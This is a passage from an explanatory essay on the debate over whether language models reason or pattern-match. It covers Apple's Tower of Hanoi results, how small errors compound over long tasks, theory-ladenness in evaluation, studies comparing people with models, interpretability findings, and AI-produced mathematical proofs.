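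But a memorised program would pass this test too. Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses, and its solution is a few lines long. The request for 15 disks doesn't make the task any harder, since the same function works for 3 disks or 15. Marcus and Apple's appendix both compare the situation to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand: software could give the answer, but the teacher wants to know whether the student understands the method. A program for an unfamiliar puzzle would be much stronger evidence than one for Tower of Hanoi. (Whether a model's use of tools should count as its own reasoning is a separate question, taken up in the next section.)

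Apple's experiment in giving models the algorithm has a similar weakness. Shojaee and colleagues added pseudocode for the recursive solution to the Tower of Hanoi prompt, but accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. This surprised them because they expected following a method to take much less work than discovering one. Critics replied that the models already knew the method, so the pseudocode added no new information. In the revised paper, the group therefore repeated the experiment with Checker Jumping, which they consider less familiar, and again saw no meaningful improvement.

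The new pseudocode, though, is a backtracking search, which tells the model to try each possible move and go back when it gets stuck. A model following it still has to search for the solution, so the second experiment cannot show that models fail to carry out a solution they already have. The Tower of Hanoi result is more useful because, if the models did know the method, their difficulty was in carrying it out.

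### How small errors add up

Could an occasional slip explain the whole collapse? If a model makes each move correctly with probability p, independently of the others, and never repairs a mistake, it completes t moves with probability

pᵗ.

A model with 99% accuracy per move solves the Tower of Hanoi with 5 disks (31 moves) about 73% of the time, with 7 disks (127 moves) 28% of the time, and with 8 disks (255 moves) 8% of the time. At 10 disks the chance is about 1 in 29,000. Because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, a graph of success rate against number of disks appears to show a sudden collapse, even though the model's accuracy per move stays the same.

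The theoretical bound in *Faith and Fate* relies on the same idea that when every step carries some risk of error, the chance of a fully correct answer shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. Lawsen objects that such arguments ignore a model's ability to notice its limits and adapt. The bound also does not distinguish reasoning from pattern matching, since it applies equally to a sound procedure with occasional slips.

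Apple's data on first errors fit this simple model in some ways. At 99% accuracy per move, the first error in a long solution comes at move 100 on average, which is about where Apple observed it with 10 disks. Individual runs would vary widely, with about 39% going wrong within 50 moves and 37% getting past 100. Shojaee and colleagues think it inconsistent that a language model sometimes fails before move 50 with 12 disks but gets past move 100 with 10, but single runs would often differ that much by chance.

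However, a constant error rate per move does not fit the change in accuracy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the 5-disk puzzle nearly every time. If that means 95% of the time, its accuracy per move was about 99.8%, and at that rate it would have solved the 8-disk puzzle about 66% of the time. It almost never did, so its accuracy per move must have fallen as the puzzles grew. This is consistent with both readings, since larger puzzles are rarer in training data and also require the model to keep track of more.

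Apple ran its own test of the slip explanation by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model always choose the most probable token instead of leaving the choice partly to chance. DeepSeek-R1 then collapsed at 8 disks, whereas with ordinary sampling it still solved 18.2% of 8-disk puzzles and collapsed at 9. (That percentage is impossible with the usual 25 answers but matches 2 out of 11, so the sample size was probably different.) Shojaee and colleagues conclude that sampling is not the main cause, which seems right. But temperature zero removes only errors from unlucky draws. The model still writes a wrong token when that token is the most probable, and these errors can add up.

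### When the plan is given

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that Apple's models failed at execution, meaning carrying out a plan, rather than at planning. They point out that the models followed the correct plan for many moves before going wrong. Under the simple model above, the number of steps a system can complete with a success rate of one half is

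H = ln(0.5) / ln(p),

or about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. A small gain in accuracy per step can therefore make a very large difference to the length of task a model can finish.

To test execution alone, they gave models a dictionary of five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning and no knowledge from training. Most models got the first addition right almost every time. Without a chain of thought, though, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the first group, was more likely than not to have made an error within 15 turns, and accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on.

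Part of the fall came from the growing length of the conversation. To look for another cause, Sinha and colleagues replaced some of the model's earlier answers with wrong ones. The more errors the earlier answers contained, the worse the model did at turn 100, an effect they call self-conditioning. A system trained to continue text in the most likely way will tend to follow a series of mistakes with another mistake. Larger models handled long conversations better but were no better at handling earlier errors. Those errors did not affect the Qwen3 models with thinking switched on.

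That last result limits how much self-conditioning can explain about Apple's study, where the models with thinking collapsed too. But the execution argument doesn't depend on self-conditioning. When models had to process many words in a single turn, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors are independent, GPT-5's result corresponds to about 99.99% accuracy per step. A sum is easier than Tower of Hanoi in one way, because its parts can be added in any order, while every Tower of Hanoi move depends on the position before it.

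*LEAD* (2026), a paper on long reasoning tasks, distinguishes puzzle errors in which a model chooses the wrong move from those in which it records the move's result wrongly. In Checker Jumping, GPT-5.2 mostly recorded the new position wrongly, often in long rows of identical checkers. In Tower of Hanoi, where every disk has its own number, o4-mini mostly chose the wrong move. The Tower of Hanoi result does not fit easily with the simple explanation that models know what to do and only make mistakes when writing it down. However, a model that knows the method but loses its place in it would also choose wrong moves.

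*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that solved Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without error. It used GPT-4.1-mini, a small non-reasoning model. The model did not have to keep track of its place in the solution, because each call asked for only one move and the resulting position, which a program passed to the next call. The system discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, and for each move it kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of any other.

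If a single answer is right with probability p and all the wrong answers agree, the right one wins such a vote with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)³).

Meyerson and colleagues measured roughly one error per thousand answers. At that rate, a model would have practically no chance of completing a million moves correctly without voting. Voting raises the chance to about 99.9% if the errors are independent. The errors weren't entirely independent, since one move took 18 rounds of voting.

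Every prompt in MAKER supplied a method that works for any even number of disks, along with the current position and the previous move, so the results don't show whether the model could have found a solution by itself. Meyerson and colleagues say they were testing execution. MAKER does show that errors need not build up over a long task if something outside the model keeps track of the position and checks each move by voting. The error rate per move also stayed about the same as they added disks, which suggests that Apple's models failed because they had to keep track of a long solution, not because the puzzle was large. Few of the million positions are likely to have appeared in any training text, so the model must have been applying the stated rule to positions it had never seen.

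## How background theories decide what counts as evidence

Both sides mostly accept the same numbers, including the finding that chains of thought became shorter on the largest of Apple's puzzles. Apple's researchers interpreted this as evidence of a fundamental limit, while a critic who reran part of the study thought the models were sensibly declining to write out thousands of moves. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace such disputes to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition.

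Philosophers of science call observation theory-laden, meaning that what people think they see depends partly on the theories they already hold. In *Patterns of Discovery* (1958), N. R. Hanson imagines two astronomers watching the same dawn. Tycho Brahe, who believes that the sun circles the earth, sees the sun rise, while Johannes Kepler, who believes that the earth turns, sees the horizon drop away from a stationary sun.

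According to the related Duhem–Quine thesis, a theory predicts a test result only together with auxiliary assumptions, the extra premises that connect the theory to the test. If the prediction fails, the theory or at least one of the assumptions is false, but logic alone doesn't identify which. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's law of gravity and gave up the assumption that they knew all the planets. They found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also strayed, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, but it didn't exist, and the error was in Newton's theory.

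In tests of language models, the theory might be "this model can reason", and the auxiliary assumptions include "the model was trying to answer". The table applies this distinction to one result from each of the four main papers.

| Result | Pattern-matching reading | Reasoning reading | Assumption behind the sceptical conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Faith and Fate*: fine-tuned GPT-3 multiplies small numbers well but fails on larger ones | It had no stored fragments for larger problems | It learned a limited method, and other models may learn the full one | What this model failed to learn, no transformer can learn |
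| *Embers of Autoregression*: GPT-4 often decodes a shift of 3 but almost never a shift of 2 | It had seen far more text with a shift of 3 | It had a noisy procedure that worked better with practice | A general procedure works about equally well on common and rare cases |
| *GSM-Symbolic*: an irrelevant clause lowers accuracy | Models turn every number into an operation | Models took the clause as a hint | Models and researchers understood the question in the same way |
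| *The Illusion of Thinking*: accuracy collapses at about 8 disks, even with the algorithm in the prompt | Models had no general procedure to follow | Models lost their place, slipped or stopped trying | A system that can follow a procedure can follow it for hundreds of steps |

Some of these results are still evidence under a weaker assumption. People also do better on practised cases, so we shouldn't expect a reasoner to score exactly the same on both ciphers. But the gap between GPT-4's two scores was much larger than practice usually produces in someone who knows the method. The Tower of Hanoi result depends more on its assumption, because following a rule correctly for 255 moves requires reliability as well as knowing the rule.

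### What would count against a definition?

Mirzadeh and colleagues think of reasoning as taking logical steps towards a novel goal. Before evidence can count for or against a model on this definition, someone has to decide how new the goal must be. Valeria's toy problem has new numbers, but it is solved the same way as Sophie's. Someone also has to decide whether the logical steps must be the ones that produced the answer, or whether the model only has to write them down.

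The second question matters because the written steps may have little to do with the answer. *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, a July 2026 essay in Quanta Magazine, collects the evidence. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct chains of thought with incorrect or irrelevant ones, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. Another group found that 30% to 60% of the "thinking steps" in leading open reasoning models had minimal effect on their answers to mathematics questions. Kambhampati's working hypothesis is that these models perform "approximate retrieval", which lies between pattern matching and reasoning but is closer to pattern matching. On this account, a chain of thought helps a model the way mumbling can jog a person's memory, and its exact wording hardly matters.

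This evidence also weakens some arguments on Kambhampati's own side. If a sensible chain of thought is poor evidence of how a model reached its answer, so is a muddled one. Apple's finding that models went on to explore wrong solutions after reaching a correct one is therefore weaker evidence than it seems about how they arrived at their answers.

Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, takes a stricter line. Common definitions describe reasoning as thinking about something logically and systematically. A language model, Højer argues, is a Markov kernel, a function that takes a text x and returns a probability for every possible next token, written κ(· | x). Training makes these probabilities match the data, and nothing in it enforces logic. What looks like reasoning is then an approximate regularity in κ, which Højer proposes to measure in two ways. If t is a change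 to the text that preserves its logic, such as a new name in a word problem, the probabilities should hardly move:

distance(κ(· | x), κ(· | t(x))) ≤ ε.

And if y follows from x by a logical rule, the model should almost certainly write y:

κ(y | x) ≥ 1 − δ.

The distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. Suppose a model gives the correct next token a probability of 95% in Sophie's problem and 90% in a version that changes only her name. Then ε is at least 0.05. A perfectly logical system would have ε and δ of zero.

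These would be useful measurements, but Højer says they would only illustrate the stability of κ. Even a model with ε and δ of zero would not be reasoning in Højer's sense, so no test result could count against the view. Højer nevertheless cites the failures in *GSM-Symbolic* and *The Illusion of Thinking* to support it. The view is easier to defend as a proposal about words, and Højer recommends replacing "reasoning" with "inference", which has fewer psychological connotations.

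The Markov description is also too broad, because any program on a computer with finite memory moves from state to state by a fixed rule, including a program that checks logical proofs. Højer could reply that a programmer builds the logic into a proof checker, whereas training a language model only rewards prediction, but a training goal doesn't determine what a network learns to meet it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, call this kind of argument the "Re-description Fallacy", because describing a model as next-token prediction or matrix multiplication cannot settle a question about the mechanisms inside it.

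Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about abduction in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* Abduction is inference to a plausible explanation, such as supposing that it rained after seeing a wet lawn. In their view, models generate candidate explanations from learned associations but do not check them against reality. They accept that other software can add such checks, but write that this "only proves the point".

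"Pattern matching" can be just as hard to define. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, report that language models can turn "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" into "He dragged a spare chair". They attribute this to pattern matching, but the patterns must be quite abstract, since the content words are nonsense. If patterns can be that abstract, the pattern-matching reading no longer predicts failure on unfamiliar problems and is hard to distinguish from the reasoning reading.

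### Competence, performance and excuses

In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) draw on psychology to argue for looking beyond test scores. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success, and competence as its capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or know the subject and perform badly because of panic. Psychologists consider both possibilities when they test people, but Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers who test language models almost always consider only the first, so they discount successes as possible cheating but accept failures as evidence that the model lacks competence.

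Millière and Rathkopf describe three ways in which a competent model might fail:

- **The test demands an extra skill.** Asked which of "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" is better, a model may choose wrongly. Yet it may still give the grammatical sentence a higher probability, which is a more direct test of whether it tracks grammar.
- **The model has too little room to compute.** The same model may fail a problem when it has to answer at once and solve it when it can write a chain of thought.
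- **Another mechanism interferes.** Small networks trained on modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock) can learn a general method while memorised answers still lower their scores on new problems.

One dispute concerns letter analogies, such as "ABC is to ABE as MNO is to what?". Models did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the new alphabet, which models do poorly without running code. People have to count too, but they can look back at the alphabet on the page.

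Such explanations can become excuses. Millière and Buckner warn that a claim about performance limits needs independent evidence, which researchers seldom provide even for people. Neptune was a good explanation because astronomers could look for it. Similarly, researchers can remove a supposed obstacle and see whether the model still fails. Apple's unsolvable river crossings need no such test. For Tower of Hanoi, the test counted against output length as the explanation, because Gemini still failed when it had to give only a few moves at a time.

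A newer explanation has not yet been tested in this way. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that Apple's results came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have it. Anyone with access to the newer models could check this prediction by rerunning the puzzles. A defender who offers a new excuse after every failure, without saying which failure would count as evidence, is in no better position than Højer.

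### Tools and partial ability

Apple's researchers want to exclude tools to see whether the model can carry out the steps itself. Their critic questions judging the model apart from the system people use, which often includes a tool for running code. A person given a puzzle that takes 1,023 moves would probably write a program too, and recognising when to do so is part of intelligence.

The two sides are answering different questions. Apple's test bears on what the network can execute unaided, so it makes sense to exclude tools. Failure on that test doesn't show that a system with tools cannot solve the problem, or that the network doesn't understand it. But anyone who counts tools as part of the system must also credit them for some of its successes. Kambhampati argues that today's best systems do well partly because ordinary software guides and checks their output.

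The critic also objects to treating reasoning as something a system either has or lacks. People catch balls without solving differential equations, and mathematicians rely heavily on intuition. On this view, a learner may begin by memorising examples, then pick up shallow rules of thumb, and eventually find rules that apply widely, so the useful question is how widely a model's rules apply. This fits the mixed results on ciphers better than an all-or-nothing notion does. But it could make the claim that models reason too easy to satisfy, since almost any system has rules that extend a little way, so the claim needs to come with a prediction about where a model's rules will stop working.

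### People on similar tests

Many tests of models assume that irrelevant changes in content would not affect a real reasoner. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, checked whether people meet this standard. They gave 142 people and 46 models short everyday scenarios with a blank and two possible completions, so guessing would score 50%. The scenarios came in 11 types, each with two forms. In one form, the task was to choose the outcome of an action, and in the other, its cause.

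People averaged only 71%. In one scenario, a painting is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the question is where the painting is now. It is still north, but people scored 58% on questions of this type about nearby objects and 64% when the object was a distant city, although the logic is identical. Both people and models did well when soup was on the stove and Ali turned the stove on, but they often failed when the soup was on the table, where it gets colder. Inattention does not seem to explain the errors, because in a second group of 70 people, those who got a question wrong tended to get it wrong again when it reappeared, and some defended their answers.

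Gemma-4-12b best matched people's answers. It averaged 61%, but its results across the 22 combinations of scenario and form correlated at 0.89 with people's accuracy. To find out why, Studdiford and Lupyan identified neurons that responded to specific content and neurons that responded to the structure of a problem, then altered their activity. The content-sensitive neurons contributed disproportionately to the match with people. The researchers conclude that everyday reasoning relies heavily on pattern matching in both people and models.

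That is a serious problem for anyone who concludes that a model cannot reason because content affects its answers, since the same argument would apply to people. The finding is weaker evidence about the best models. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%, both well above people, and their answers resembled people's less. The mechanism that makes Gemma human-like may not be what makes these models more accurate.

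A second study, *The Riddle Riddle*, found that people and models made opposite mistakes. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) took 30 riddles from the internet and removed the trick from each. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is the horse's name. In the altered version, the cowboy leaves on Monday, and the answer is that Monday is three days after Friday. Nine models answered every question ten times, and 100 people answered six questions each.

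| | Genuine riddles | Riddles without the trick |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

When models got the altered riddles wrong, 90.8% of their errors came from answering as though there were a trick. Fascendini and colleagues also gave the models the first 40% of each genuine riddle and asked for the rest. The models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. This is good evidence that memorised riddles interfered with the answers.

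The result is weaker evidence that people reason more flexibly than the models. Fascendini and colleagues excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle, whereas the models knew many of them, and a person who had often heard the cowboy riddle might also blurt out the horse's name. None of the models used a thinking mode. "How is this possible?" is an odd question when nothing is puzzling, so the models may have taken it as a hint, although people saw the same wording and mostly answered literally. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop and switched to literal answers in most cases, so the weakness varies between models.

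In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute calls AI a form of "alien intelligence" and recommends borrowing methods from the study of babies and animals, which, like AI, may not approach a test as adults do. Millière and Rathkopf reject the assumption that a model lacks real competence because it solves a problem differently from a person, which they call "mechanistic chauvinism". An unfamiliar algorithm that works for new numbers would count as competence at addition, unlike a giant table of memorised sums.

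### Inside a model

Researchers can distinguish a table from an algorithm more directly by examining a network's internal activity. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, did this for arithmetic, logic, computer code and language. A network represents its input as vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Simply adding a vector for each symbol would lose their order, so that 4 − 7 and 7 − 4 would look the same. One solution is to pair each symbol, or filler, with its position, or role. In the fraction 3/7, the fillers are 3 and 7 and the roles are numerator and denominator. The whole expression then becomes

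W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b,

where f and r are the vectors for a filler and its role. The operation ⊗ multiplies every number in one by every number in the other, while W and b convert the result into the network's own format.

McCoy and colleagues fitted equations of this kind to the internal vectors of GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI. They then replaced the model's vectors for the input with the ones the equations produced and let it answer. In each of six tasks, its accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of normal. The arithmetic problems were small, such as 7 + −6 × 3.

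They also edited single parts of a problem. For −2 + 3 × −4, they subtracted the vector for "3 in this position" and added the vector for "8 in this position". If the model relies on this structure, its answer should change from −14 to −34. This type of edit worked 97.8% of the time, and the average across 31 types was 90.3%. A stored association between a whole problem and its answer would not produce this behaviour, so this is good evidence that the model breaks problems into parts and uses those parts.

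In a further test, McCoy and colleagues fitted the equations without certain pairings of filler and role, then checked whether the equations still worked for those pairings. The equations performed well above the chance baseline in the other five tasks but not in arithmetic. The model may represent "3 in first position" as a single item when doing arithmetic, although noise could also explain the failure. The study also doesn't establish how the model gets from these representations to an answer. It could use a general method for multiplying, or recall small products much as people recall their times tables.

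McCoy also led the 2023 cipher study, and the two results are compatible. McCoy and colleagues now argue that networks approximate symbolic systems without fully becoming them, so networks could still have statistical biases like those GPT-4 showed on ciphers. Newsroom America's *Yale-Led Study Offers Clues on How AI Chatbots 'Reason' Like Humans* (2026) very probably reported on this newer work in October. In that article, McCoy compares a model's symbolic structure to a pointillist painting, whose pattern is visible only when the viewer steps back from the dots.

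### New proofs and new methods

A model cannot have memorised the answer to a problem that nobody has solved. In May 2026 an OpenAI reasoning model solved the unit distance problem, a well-known open problem in mathematics. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, improving even slightly on the standard approximations is as hard as solving the hardest problems in a large class. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

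By the definition that Mirzadeh and colleagues use, this looks like reasoning, because the goal was new and a computer can check the logical steps. In Kambhampati's account of such successes, developers can reward correct steps in mathematics and code, so a model absorbs many examples of what steps look like and combines them into a plausible result that software or people can verify. That could explain a proof that combines known techniques in a new order. It explains a new construction less well, because there was nothing to retrieve, unless "retrieval" includes assembling ideas that no one had put together before, which is very close to what others call reasoning.

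In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI found much less originality in the models it tested. It asked them to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Those who think models match patterns can attribute the low scores to the answer being missing from the training data. Those who think models reason can reply that the models lacked research judgement, or enough experiments to learn from, in a field where feedback is slow and expensive.

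The explanation given by those who think the models reason needs a test, such as giving the models a larger budget. But the comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage, because Epoch AI compared them with a method already known to work and didn't count the researchers who looked for a better one and found nothing. In mathematics, the same kind of selection favours the models, because solved conjectures make news and failed attempts usually don't.
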